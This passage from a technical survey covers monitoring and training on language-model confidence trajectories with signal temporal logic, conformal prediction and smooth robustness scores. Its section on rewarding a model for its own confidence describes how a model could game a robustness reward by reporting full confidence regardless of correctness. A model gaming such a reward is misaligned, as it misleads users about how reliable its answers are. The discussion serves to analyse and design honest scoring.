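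A monitor can settle "eventually" and "always" formulas at different times. One step above 0.8 makes ◇[0,4] (c > 0.8) true whatever comes later, but the monitor can't call it false until the fifth step. A single step below 0.5 makes □[0,4] (c ≥ 0.5) false at once, while confirming that it is true requires all five steps. Until a formula is settled, the verdict is "unknown", which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) lists as a third possible output beside true and false.

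The eventual confidence formula can therefore show early that an answer has passed, but it can't give early warning of a bad one. The formulas for sharp drops and smoothness are "always" formulas, so a monitor can raise an alarm at the first bad step.

### Bounds on the final robustness

A verdict of "unknown" doesn't distinguish an answer that needs a small rise in confidence to pass from one that needs a large rise. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces it with an interval that contains every robustness value the finished signal could still have. Each step that has arrived contributes its actual score, while each step still to come contributes the lowest and highest scores its predicate could have. The usual minimum and maximum rules then apply separately to the lower and upper ends.

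Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so an unseen step can score from −0.8 to +0.2 on c > 0.8, and from −0.5 to +0.5 on c ≥ 0.5. The table shows the intervals for the running example.

| After step | Confidence | ◇[0,4] (c > 0.8) | □[0,4] (c ≥ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | −0.80 to +0.20 | −0.50 to +0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 to +0.20 | −0.50 to +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.10 to +0.20 | −0.50 to +0.10 |
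| 3 | 0.40 | −0.10 to +0.20 | −0.50 to −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.00 to +0.20 | −0.50 to −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

A formula is certainly true once the lower end of its robustness interval is positive, and certainly false once the upper end is negative. "Always above 0.5" fails at step 3, but the "eventually" formula stays undecided until step 5, the last step. Until then, its upper end stays at +0.20 because the model could still become completely confident at the next step.

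Deshmukh and colleagues, like Donzé and Maler, count a formula with zero robustness as satisfied, so by their definition eventual confidence is already settled at step 4. But the strict formula would be false if the value at step 5 were also 0.80, so a monitor for it has to wait until the lower end is positive.

The rules from Deshmukh and colleagues can give a wider range of scores than is possible, although the paper states that the range is exact for any formula. It is exact for the two formulas in the table. For example, one side of "c > 0.5 or c ≤ 0.5" must hold at an unseen step, so the true range is 0 to +0.5. The rules give −0.5 to +0.5 because they treat the two predicates as if both could take their worst values at once. The range for smoothness is also too wide after step 4, because the rules allow for a last change as large as 1 when confidence is at 0.80 and can fall by at most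 0.80. These wider ranges still contain the true score, so they delay a verdict without making it wrong.

The method also assumes that the monitor knows when the signal will end, but a model may stop early, for example at step 3. If the monitor ignores missing steps, the formulas in the table still get final scores inside their predicted intervals. Eventual confidence, for example, would get a final score of −0.10 after three steps. A formula that covers only later steps can score outside its interval. If an answer ends after two steps, ◇[2,4] (c > 0.8) scores −∞, while the predicted interval was −0.8 to +0.2.

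For signals with one value per token, memory matters too. Deshmukh and colleagues show that several formulas without time limits need only one or two stored numbers, however long the signal is. One of these formulas is ◇ (φ ∧ ◇ψ), the pattern of a dip followed by a recovery. If p is the score of φ at the newest step and q the score of ψ, the monitor updates

T = max( T, min(q, M), min(q, p) ), and then M = max( M, p ).

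M is the best dip so far, and T is the robustness so far. With a dip below 0.5 and a recovery above 0.7, T in the running example is −0.10 for the first three steps and +0.10 from step 4 on. The full calculation earlier also gave +0.10.

In experiments on industrial car models and an automatic grader for an online course, ending a simulation once the verdict was certain usually saved 10% to 20% of the running time. Monitoring added less than 1%. DeepConf's stopping rule works on the same principle, since once a chain's windowed confidence falls below the threshold, the chain can no longer satisfy "always above the threshold". But the only certainty is about whether the chain satisfies the formula. Mallappa's audit found that, for one small model, this kind of stopping was no better than sampling fewer chains.

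### Confidence from one video frame to the next

Object detectors posed a similar problem before anyone applied STL to chains of thought. A detector marks the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each frame of a video and attaches a probability to each label. These probabilities fluctuate from frame to frame even when the object hardly changes. Ordinary STL is awkward for tracking them because it needs a fixed set of signals, while objects enter and leave the picture. Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced timed quality temporal logic for this case in 2018. It adds "for every object" and "for some object" to the temporal operators, and it uses freeze operators to compare an object with itself in another frame.

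*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents an online monitor for this logic and a spatial extension of it. One requirement, for consistent detection, is that if an object away from the image's edges has a probability above 0.8, the same object must have been in the previous frame with a probability above 0.7. For a confidence trajectory c, the equivalent would be that whenever c is above 0.8, its previous value was above 0.7. Because this depends only on the current and previous values, a monitor can decide it at every frame without waiting for later ones.

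The requirement is motivated by detectors that lose an object, or become unsure of it, after detecting it confidently. The formula does not catch the drop itself. An object that falls from 0.9 to 0.3 passes because 0.3 is not above 0.8, so the "if" condition is not met. The formula is violated only if the probability then jumps back above 0.8. The running example also passes, despite its drop from 0.70 to 0.40, because only step 5 exceeds 0.8 and step 4 is at 0.80.

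Balakrishnan and colleagues timed the monitor on a standard detector in a driving simulator. Checking this requirement took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 0.54 milliseconds with ten. The experiment shows that such monitoring is fast enough, but not that it is useful, because they do not report how many violations the monitor found or whether violations coincided with detection errors.

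Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, limit drops directly. In their spatio-temporal perception logic, an object's probability must not fall by more than 10% within the next two seconds, unless the camera's frame rate drops below 10 per second during the first of them:

□ ∀ Id₁@x ( drop → slow camera ), where

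drop = ◇ ∃ Id₂ ( Id₂ = Id₁ ∧ τ − x ≤ 2 ∧ P(Id₂) < 0.9 · P(Id₁) ),

slow camera = ○◇ ( frames since x / seconds since x < 10 ∧ τ − x ≤ 1 ).

Here ∀ means "for every object" and ∃ "for some object", x stores the current frame, τ is the present time, and P is the probability of the object's label.

In their example, a car has probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 in three frames. The first frame sets a minimum of 90% of 0.7, or 0.63, which 0.64 just passes. The second sets a minimum of 0.81, which 0.64 fails because it is a 29% drop from 0.9. The last frame passes because no frame follows it. The condition fails only at the second frame, but the whole formula is false because "always" requires the condition to hold at every frame.

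Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider this too strict and offer a version that checks an object only when it first appears. The car passes this check. This version may suit a detector that should quickly reach high confidence in new objects, but a monitor using it to detect a loss of confidence would miss the fall from 0.9 to 0.64.

The original perception formula detects gradual declines that the no-sharp-drop property from the earlier sections can miss, because that property compares only neighbouring steps. For example, if confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.85 to 0.80, it never falls by more than 6% in one step, but the perception formula detects the decline because 0.80 is below 0.81.

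They also applied the formula to six real video frames and reported one violation, a cyclist whose probability fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Their printed data contain a second violation, in which the probability of the object numbered 2 falls from 0.80 in the fifth frame to 0.62 in the sixth, below that frame's limit of 0.72. The positions in the data suggest that the formula compared two different detections here, rather than catching a real loss of confidence. Number 2 is a pedestrian in the fifth frame and a cyclist in the sixth, where the pedestrian has become number 3. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the numbers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly.

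Trajectories of token probabilities have this problem at every step, because each value belongs to a different piece of text. A drop may mean only that the next sentence was harder to word. The probability of one particular answer, which Yu and colleagues recorded after each step, is more like a correctly tracked object. But the final answer is unknown during generation, so a monitor would have to follow whichever answer is currently most probable.

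The perception monitor of Hekmatnejad and colleagues works offline on complete recordings, and neither group tested a language model.

### Predicting the rest of the signal

Deshmukh and colleagues' intervals are wide because they account for every possible future. A monitor can narrow them by predicting the coming values, but its results then depend on those predictions.

In *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ma, Stankovic and colleagues (2020) developed STL-U, a logic for monitoring a model's predictions. They run a recurrent neural network many times to predict a sequence of future values, randomly switching off different connections each time. The predictions for each future moment form a normal distribution, from which they take an interval at a chosen confidence level. The sequence of intervals is called a flowpipe. A flowpipe strongly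 satisfies a formula if every sequence inside it satisfies the formula, and weakly satisfies the formula if at least one does. Given a formula, the monitor can also find the confidence levels at which the formula is sure to hold.

The guarantee applies to the flowpipe and does not ensure that the real signal stays inside it. For N samples with mean θ and standard deviation σ, the interval is θ ± kσ/√N, where k would normally be 1.96 for a 95% level. This interval measures how precisely the samples determine the average prediction. With 30 samples it is θ ± 0.36σ, and a single value drawn from the same normal distribution would fall inside it only about 28% of the time. "Under 95% confidence" therefore does not mean that the requirement has a 95% chance of holding.

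Ma and colleagues tested STL-U on air quality in China and traffic in New York. They chose how the network estimates uncertainty based on how well the monitor's verdicts matched the real outcomes, which worked better than six standard criteria. A verdict can also depend on the exact threshold. In their data, 2,807 ten-hour stretches of air quality readings stayed below an index of 50 throughout, and 2,895 stayed below 51.

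*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds robustness scores to STL-U. In its example, a diabetic patient's blood glucose must always stay above 70. The predicted range is 60 to 80 at one moment and 40 to 65 at a later one. Subtracting 70 gives scores of −10 to +10 and −30 to −5. The "always" operator takes the lower of the two minimums and the lower of the two maximums, giving −30 to −5, so every predicted sequence breaks the requirement by at least 5.

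The same calculation would narrow the interval for eventual confidence. Suppose after step 3 of the running example, a network predicts confidence of 0.60 to 0.85 for step 4 and 0.75 to 0.95 for step 5. The final robustness then lies between −0.05 and +0.15, compared with −0.10 and +0.20 without a prediction. Dong and colleagues prove that if the lower bound is positive, the flowpipe strongly satisfies the formula. The proof does not cover actual values outside the predicted ranges.

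A test on 30 simulated patients, using predictions for the next 30 minutes, compared the monitor with an STL monitor that checked only the average prediction.

| Patients | Average warning time, old → new | F1 score, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 → 23.0 minutes | 0.54 → 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 → 23.1 minutes | 0.78 → 0.71 |
| Children | 10.6 → 18.7 minutes | 0.88 → 0.90 |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. The earlier warnings are largely a result of the method's design, because the worst predicted sequence crosses a limit no later than the average one. The F1 scores are therefore more informative, and they improved greatly only for adults. Using the monitor to adjust insulin doses raised the share of time that adults' glucose stayed in the healthy range from 90.9% to 96.3%. The absolute gain was smaller for adolescents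 and larger for children. Dong and colleagues also applied the method to simulated driving, but not to a language model.

### A guarantee based on past errors

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can provide a guarantee about the real signal without assuming that the predictor is good. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to robustness. They need a set of K finished runs that played no part in training the predictor. For each one, they pretend to have seen only the first part, predict the rest, and record the error

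R = predicted robustness − actual robustness.

They sort the errors and take as C the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the failure rate they are willing to accept. For a new run,

actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The reason is simple. If the new run comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors.

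Suppose we have 19 finished answers and accept δ = 0.1. Then C is the 18th smallest prediction error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Say it is 0.07. If the predicted robustness of a new answer is +0.12, its actual robustness is at least +0.05 with 90% probability. Stricter guarantees need more data. For δ = 0.05, we need at least 19 answers, and with fewer C becomes infinite.

The guarantee requires that the runs be independent and come from the same distribution as the new one, that the formula have bounded intervals, and that the time of the check and the value of δ be fixed in advance. A program that checks after each of five steps could get one overall guarantee by dividing δ by five. The probability is an average over all runs, so a 95% bound for a mixture of questions might hold for 99% of easy ones and a much smaller share of hard ones.

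Lindemann and colleagues also state that if the predicted robustness exceeds C, the formula holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Their probabilities are unconditional, so the theorem limits the share of all runs that pass the monitor and then fail, which is easy to misread as the share of passed runs that fail. If δ is 0.05 and the monitor passes only 100 of 1,000 answers, about 50 of those 100 could fail without breaking the guarantee.

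A second, indirect method bounds every future value and then computes the worst robustness within those bounds. This shows which part of a formula is at risk, but the method must split δ among all the future steps. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 99 when an answer has five steps left.

One experiment used 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05 to monitor a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres. The bound on the error held in 96 of 100 test flights, close to the guaranteed 95%. With both methods, every flight that the monitor passed met the requirement. In simulated driving with 200 calibration runs, the bound for a lane-keeping requirement held in 95 of 100 drives for each of two controllers.

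The assumption that the source stays constant would be hard to maintain for a chatbot, since users bring new topics and developers update the model. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses runs whose distribution differs from that of the calibration data. A more basic problem is that the guarantee concerns the shape of the confidence trajectory, so if wrong answers often satisfy the formula, a 95% guarantee that an answer will satisfy it does not protect against error. Lindemann and colleagues tested aircraft and cars, so their results do not show how predictable a language model's confidence is.

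### Sampling the possible signals

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that handles noisy measurements. Its formulas can include a required probability, for example that a car keeps a safe distance for ten seconds with probability at least 0.99. The tool models sensor errors by comparing old readings with the true values. For each new reading, it generates many signals that could have produced that reading, computes the robustness of each, and calculates the share with a positive score.

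The guarantee covers the counting. To estimate the share to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 738 samples, and for ε = 0.01 with the same δ it is 18,445. If the error model is wrong, more samples only give a more precise estimate of what that model implies.

A language model's confidence has no obvious equivalent of the true value that SENTIL needs. One can check a thermometer against a better thermometer, but no reference instrument measures how confident a model is at step 3. Asking the model for its confidence several times would show how much the answers vary, which is useful when a score is close to a threshold, but it would not show whether the answers are all too high.

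Quansah and Bonnah tested SENTIL on driving, an insulin pump and biological rhythms. In one simulated drive, the car stayed within its lane limits at a busy junction, but uncertainty about the pedestrians' movements reduced the estimated chance of avoiding a collision to 0.94. The car slowed down, and the estimate rose back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds. The paper's text gives a speedup of 14 to 31 times over a leading STL monitor, but the accompanying table gives 35 to 63 times. Either would be fast enough for monitoring a model's text output, since the table lists 8 to 17 milliseconds for a signal of 100,000 values.

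### Separating doubt from lack of evidence

A confidence of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, a 2026 paper, keep the two apart. In place of one number, each step has an "opinion" made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for a claim and s against it,

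b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 50 observations supporting the claim and 50 against it, the opinion is about (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). If the claim has a prior probability of 0.5, both opinions have an expected probability of 0.5.

"Eventually" and "always" also work differently. They combine the evidence from successive steps about one lasting claim, rather than taking a maximum or minimum. Suppose every step supplies three observations for the claim and one against, and the combination rule adds them up. Belief is 0.50 after one step, 0.60 after two and 0.68 after five, while uncertainty falls from 0.33 to 0.09. If "eventually" requires a belief of at least 0.6 and an uncertainty of at most 0.2, it becomes true at step 2, whereas the maximum of the single-step beliefs would stay at 0.50.

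Adding up evidence is valid only if the observations are independent. The steps of a model's answer are not independent, because each builds on the text before it. If the model repeats a mistake five times, adding would count the repetitions as five separate pieces of evidence. Herd and colleagues mention other rules, such as averaging, for evidence that is not independent. They deliberately set no default, so the same formula can give different verdicts on the same answer, depending on the rule chosen. Their intended applications are robots and automated vehicles, and they illustrate the logic with a simple example rather than testing it on language models.

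### Rewriting after an alarm

When an alarm is raised, a program can stop the model, or it can go back to where the trouble began and have the model generate again from there, which is called re-decoding. Re-decoding suits small models in particular, because each extra attempt takes little compute.

CUSUM, the test for a sustained drop that Mallappa used as a stopping rule, can help locate where the decline started. Its running sum returns to zero whenever confidence recovers, so the last zero before the alarm is a natural estimate of the starting point. In the earlier example, the standardised values −1, −1, +0.5 and −2 gave sums of 0.5, 1.0, 0 and 1.5. With a limit of 1.2, the alarm comes at the fourth value. The sum was last zero at the third, so the program would keep the first three segments and resample the fourth.

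Re-decoding may remove the wrong passages. Because confidence dips at words such as "Wait" in both correct and incorrect chains, a sensitive monitor would delete many passages that begin with them, including those in which the model identifies a mistake. Resampling until the monitor raises no alarm also favors text with high token probability, which a fluent error can have as easily as a correct step.

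Mallappa tested CUSUM on a language model only as a way to end chains, and it did no better than sampling fewer chains. Re-decoding might do better because it keeps the sound part of an answer instead of discarding the whole answer. Testing this would require comparing re-decoded answers with fresh answers that use the same number of tokens.

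## Using robustness to train and correct models

Robustness can trigger an alarm, and it can also show how to change a signal, because its derivatives give the direction each value would have to move to satisfy a formula. Engineers use these derivatives to plan robot paths and to train neural networks that predict time series.

"Shaping" can mean changing the recorded trajectory, the model's output, or its parameters. The reshaping rules of Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues change the recorded trajectory, which changes the robustness score but not the answer or the model. A program can also change the output without changing the parameters, for example by moving a predicted value back inside its limits. Training changes the parameters, and so every later output. If only the recorded trajectory has changed, a higher score isn't evidence of a better model. After training, a higher score shows that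 the model satisfies the formula more often, but this helps only if the formula is worth satisfying.

### Why plain robustness is hard to train on

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect a score, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that improves it. Robustness suits this method badly because its value depends on the confidence at a single step. In the running example (0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90), eventual confidence takes the maximum, so its derivative is 1 for step 5 and 0 for the other four. Raising step 4 from 0.80 to 0.89 would not change the score.

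With "always", each update works on whichever step is lowest at that moment. Suppose ten steps all have confidence near 0.40 and should reach 0.50, and each update raises the lowest by 0.05. Training then takes about 20 updates, while raising all ten steps together would take two. The steps of one answer share the model's parameters, so an update aimed at one step also moves the others, but the score does not ensure that they move in the right direction.

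### Smooth maximum and minimum

The usual remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth function of all the values. The log-sum-exp of n values is

smooth max = (1/k) · ln Σ exp(k·x_i),

where a larger k gives a closer approximation. If M is the true maximum, the sum is at least exp(kM), because it includes that term, and at most n·exp(kM), because no term is larger. Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives

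M ≤ smooth max ≤ M + ln(n)/k.

For the running example with k = 10, the smooth maximum is 0.944 and the true maximum is 0.90. The error of 0.044 is within the bound of ln(5)/10 = 0.161, but it can change whether a property is judged true or false. With a threshold of 0.92, eventual confidence is false and its exact robustness is −0.02, but the smooth score is +0.024.

The error is largest for flat trajectories. Five steps at 0.80 have a smooth maximum of 0.961, higher than the example's 0.944, although the confidence never reaches 0.90. Ten steps at 0.80 have a smooth maximum of 1.03, which exceeds the highest possible confidence of 1. Doubling a flat answer's length adds ln(2)/k, or 0.07 here, so training on this score would favour long answers even when the true maximum stays the same.

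*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) describes log-sum-exp and another common replacement, an average that weights each value x_i in proportion to exp(k·x_i). The table shows the derivative of each score with respect to each step for k = 10.

| Score | Value | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.944 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
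| Weighted average | 0.847 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The weighted average can't exceed the true maximum, so a positive score for "eventually" means the formula is satisfied. But the average has negative derivatives at steps 1 to 3, so training on it would push confidence down at those steps, which the formula does not require.

The errors are reversed for minimums. The true minimum of the example is 0.40, while log-sum-exp gives 0.381 and the weighted average gives 0.444. To avoid overestimating robustness, a program can therefore use the weighted average for "eventually" and log-sum-exp for "always". If the formula contains no negation, the combined score never exceeds the exact robustness, so a positive score guarantees that the formula is true.

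Raising k reduces the error but again concentrates the gradient on one step. With five steps, keeping the error bound below 0.01 requires a k of at least 161, and at that value step 5 receives almost all of the gradient. Kapoor and colleagues note that programs commonly start with a small k and raise it during training.

### Scores based on averages

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta took a different approach in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their score checks whether the formula is true and then averages over the steps accordingly. With r_t = c_t − τ and N steps, it is

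- for "always" when some step fails: (1/N) · Σ min(r_t, 0)
- for "always" when every step passes: (Π (1 + r_t))^(1/N) − 1
- for "eventually" when some step passes: (1/N) · Σ max(r_t, 0)
- for "eventually" when every step fails: 1 − (Π (1 − r_t))^(1/N)

The score always has the correct sign. With the threshold of 0.92, for which log-sum-exp gave the wrong sign, the example scores −0.23. The score also depends on how many steps fail. Consider □ (c ≥ 0.5) on two ten-step answers, one with a single step at 0.40 and the rest at 0.90, and the other with all ten steps at 0.40. Standard robustness is −0.10 for both, but this score is −0.01 for the first and −0.10 for the second. Each of the ten low steps in the second answer now receives a gradient.

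In exchange, the score loses the margin guarantee. The trajectory (0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.51) scores +0.31 on □ (c ≥ 0.5), but a fall of 0.02 at the last step makes the formula false. This contradicts Mehdipour and colleagues' statement that no disturbance smaller than the score can change the verdict. They halve each r_t first, which gives 0.16, still far above 0.02. The score also jumps from about +0.31 to zero as the last value falls past 0.50, so a program following the gradient cannot detect from it that the formula is about to fail.

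Averaging also changes the score for "eventually". A single step at 0.90 satisfies ◇ (c > 0.8), but ten steps at 0.90 score ten times as much as one such step and nine low ones. This can be an advantage for a robot. Mehdipour and colleagues planned a path that had to visit one region during steps 1 to 5 and another during steps 6 to 10. The plan that maximised the log-sum-exp score was in each region for only one step, while the averaging plan stayed for two steps in one and three in the other. In 100 simulations with random noise added to the controls, the log-sum-exp plan failed 58% of the time and the averaging plan 41%. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) replaces the sums with integrals and proves the same sign guarantee for continuous signals.

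### From a formula to a computation graph

*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) presents STLCG, a library that lets deep-learning software compute these derivatives automatically. It turns any STL formula into a computation graph, the structure that such software uses to calculate gradients. The graph has the same shape as the formula's tree, with signals entering at the predicates and scores passing up to the outermost operator.

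On the running example, ◇[0,3] □[0,1] (c ≥ 0.75) scores +0.05. The software computes the gradient by tracing that score back through the formula. The maximum for "eventually" came from "always" at step 4, and the minimum for "always" came from the predicate at step 4. The score therefore has a derivative of 1 with respect to c_4 and 0 with respect to every other confidence value. Its derivative with respect to the threshold is −1, so the same computation graph can also be used to fit a formula's numbers to data.

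STLCG processes a signal one step at a time, from last to first, which is slow for long signals. It also distorts the weighted average, because the values it processes first are averaged the most times. On the running example with k = 10, averaging step by step gives 0.823 instead of 0.847. STLCG++, the library of Kapoor and colleagues, copies the signal into a table with one column per starting step, masks the entries outside the time interval and computes every column's maximum at once. On a graphics processor, this cut computing time by about 95% in one software framework and 85% in another. For a signal of T steps, the table needs memory proportional to T², and "until" needs T³, which is about 134 million entries for 512 steps. On an ordinary processor, "until" took about nine times as long in STLCG++ as in STLCG in one framework.

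Alcan (2026), in *ScanSTL*, removes the large tables by combining neighbouring segments in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so 512 values take about nine rounds. For "until", a segment needs only two numbers: A, the lowest score of the left-hand formula, and C, the score of "until" within the segment. Joining an earlier segment to a later one gives

A = min(A₁, A₂), C = max(C₁, min(A₁, C₂)).

ScanSTL's memory use grows only in proportion to T. Over nine formulas on signals of 512 values, it was on average 243 times faster than STLCG++ at computing robustness on a CPU and 104 times faster at computing gradients. It differentiates the exact robustness, which avoids smoothing error, but still gives a gradient only to the time step that determines the robustness.

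Any of these libraries is fast enough for a nine-step confidence trajectory, so speed matters less than how they define "until". Unlike the rule used in earlier sections, all three require the left-hand formula to hold even at the step where the right-hand one becomes true. Under the earlier rule, (0.40, 0.90) satisfies (c < 0.5) U (c > 0.8) with a score of +0.10. In these libraries, the same trajectory scores −0.40, and no trajectory can satisfy the formula because confidence can't be below 0.5 and above 0.8 at once.

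The three libraries also assume evenly spaced samples. This works when intervals are measured in steps, but not when they are measured in tokens, because steps vary in how many tokens they contain. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) handle irregular spacing by shifting the time interval as the program moves from one sample to the next. They used a proof assistant to prove that their smooth score and its derivative are correct, and generated the program from the proof.

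### Correcting predictions and learning from the corrections

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *STLnet*, combine changes to the output with changes to the model. A "student" network predicts a sequence. If the prediction violates a formula, a "teacher" program finds the nearest sequence that satisfies it, where distance is the total change over all values. The student then trains on

loss = β · distance(prediction, truth) + (1 − β) · distance(prediction, corrected prediction).

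To find the nearest sequence, the teacher rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, each giving an allowed confidence range for every step, and picks the one that requires the smallest change. If the running example had to satisfy ◇ (c ≥ 0.95), there would be five alternatives, one for each step that could reach 0.95. They would require increases of 0.35, 0.25, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.05, so the teacher would raise the last step from 0.90 to 0.95.

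Ma and colleagues tested six kinds of property, each on 50,000 artificial sequences. The table shows results on four of them for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Errors are root mean squared and comparable only within a row.

| Property | Satisfied: LSTM alone → student | Error: LSTM alone → student |
|---|---|---|
| Limited change between neighbouring values | 75.6% → 97.8% | 94.3 → 90.0 |
| Values stay in range | 56.7% → 83.1% | 0.31 → 0.23 |
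| A high value eventually occurs | 0.8% → 75.6% | 2.19 → 1.15 |
| Response to an unusual event | 59.5% → 61.9% | 8.60 → 8.53 |

The teacher's own output always satisfies the formula by construction, so a user who needs a guarantee can keep the teacher running after training. In the data behind the ordinary network's 0.8%, each signal equals 1 at one moment and 0 at all others. A network that minimises squared error without knowing that moment will predict small values everywhere, which probably explains the result. With a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the student satisfied the limit on changes more often (76.1% instead of 49.4%), but its error rose from 105.2 to 111.7.

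Ma and colleagues knew that the true sequences satisfied their formulas. If a road can carry at most 1,000 cars and a network predicts 1,200, lowering the prediction to 1,000 must bring it closer to the true count. Nobody has shown that the confidence trajectories of correct answers are smooth or end high, so a similar correction could move confidence away from the right value.

### Guiding a diffusion model

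A diffusion model generates an output by starting from random noise and removing it over many passes. Kapoor and colleagues trained one to produce robot paths of 80 time steps and guided these passes with the gradient of robustness, which changes the outputs but not the trained model. One formula required the robot to stay in one region for ten time steps and in another for five steps late in the path. Of 128 paths, 62.5% satisfied it. The figure was 52.3% for a second formula, which used "until".

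Unlike STLnet's teacher, this method doesn't guarantee that a path satisfies the formula, because the model's tendency to produce paths like its training data can counteract the nudges. The paper doesn't report how often unguided paths satisfy the formula, so its results don't show how much the guidance helped.

### Logic-based losses for predicting events

Language models choose from a list of tokens rather than outputting a number, and the closest parallel comes from business software. Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, trained networks to predict the remaining events of a process, such as a patient's treatment, one event at a time. They expressed known rules in LTL on finite sequences and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

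loss = α · (prediction loss) + (1 − α) · (logic loss).

Their local version penalises any probability the network gives to an event that makes the rule impossible to satisfy. In their example, event a must at some point be followed by event b. The rule is broken only if the sequence ends while b is still missing, and the network gives this ending probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20 at two of the five positions. The logic loss is (−ln 0.85 − ln 0.80)/5 = 0.077. In the global version, the network generates whole sequences, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the average estimated probability that each sequence satisfies the rule. For three sequences with probabilities of 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02, the loss is 1.11. Choosing a discrete event normally has no gradient, so the program uses a smooth approximation of the choice.

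The largest gain came on hospital records of sepsis patients, after Mezini and colleagues randomly relabelled events at a 40% noise level. Only 4.4% of the training sequences still followed all the rules. A network trained without the logic loss produced valid sequences 58.9% of the time. With α = 0.75, the global loss raised this to 99.8% and the local loss to 98.8%.

The setup favoured the method, because Mezini and colleagues extracted the rules from the test data and then removed every test sequence that broke them. The method made the predictions follow these rules, but still brought them no closer to the real sequences. The results section describes similarity to the real sequences as comparable to the baseline, although the abstract reports improved accuracy.

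Mezini and colleagues also tried STLnet on this task, but it ran out of memory. Its list of alternatives grows quickly when operators are nested. If something must happen within five steps of each of six moments, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations before the program removes duplicates. Mezini and colleagues suggest that their own losses could work for text, but their processes had at most 51 kinds of event, far fewer than the tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

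### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

The two studies of chain-of-thought confidence only score finished answers. Even Mao, Venkat and colleagues, who train a small network to set the formulas' parameters, leave the language model unchanged.

Using robustness as a reward for the language model itself would let the model earn the most for eventual confidence and smoothness by keeping its confidence at 1.0 throughout, whether its answer is right or wrong. The hand-written scores have the same flaw. If the reward uses stated confidence, the model only has to write "100%" after every step. A model that does this and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

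Token probabilities are not much safer to train on. Raising the average probability of a text's tokens makes that text more likely, so training on "always above 0.9" would make the model more confident in whatever it had written, including its mistakes. The model could also learn to pad each step with predictable words.

A scoring rule tied to correctness counteracts this. Suppose the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the model reports confidence p, and the penalty is the squared error from the Brier score, (p − y)², with y = 1 for a right answer. The expected penalty is

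q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q, so honesty pays. Used alone, however, this rule gives a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness closes that gap. With a total reward of y − (p − y)², an honest model expects q − q(1 − q) = q², so it gains by being right more often.

Adding robustness to this reward brings back part of the problem. Suppose confidence peaks at the last step, where the model reports p, and the reward includes a bonus of λ(p − τ) for eventual confidence. The best report is then p = q + λ/2. When λ = 0.2, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by reporting 70%. A smoothness bonus has a similar effect when the model discovers a mistake. If confidence was 0.9 and should now be 0.3, the same λ makes 0.4 the best report, so the reader gets a weaker warning.

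A penalty that applies only when the formula is false avoids this distortion for honest trajectories that satisfy the formula. It still distorts honest trajectories that violate the formula, so the harm depends on how common these are.

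## Whether well-founded confidence rises steadily and changes smoothly

Probability theory limits the ways well-founded confidence can change, and these limits conflict with all three hand-written properties: eventual confidence, no sharp drops and local smoothness.

### Why honest confidence has no predictable direction

A Bayesian reasoner holds probabilities and revises them in proportion to the evidence. Suppose such a reasoner is 60% confident in an answer and is about to check it. The check passes with probability 0.75, which would raise confidence to 0.8. If it fails, the answer is certainly wrong. The expected confidence after the check is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before. This holds for any check:

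E[c_(t+1) | everything known at step t] = c_t.

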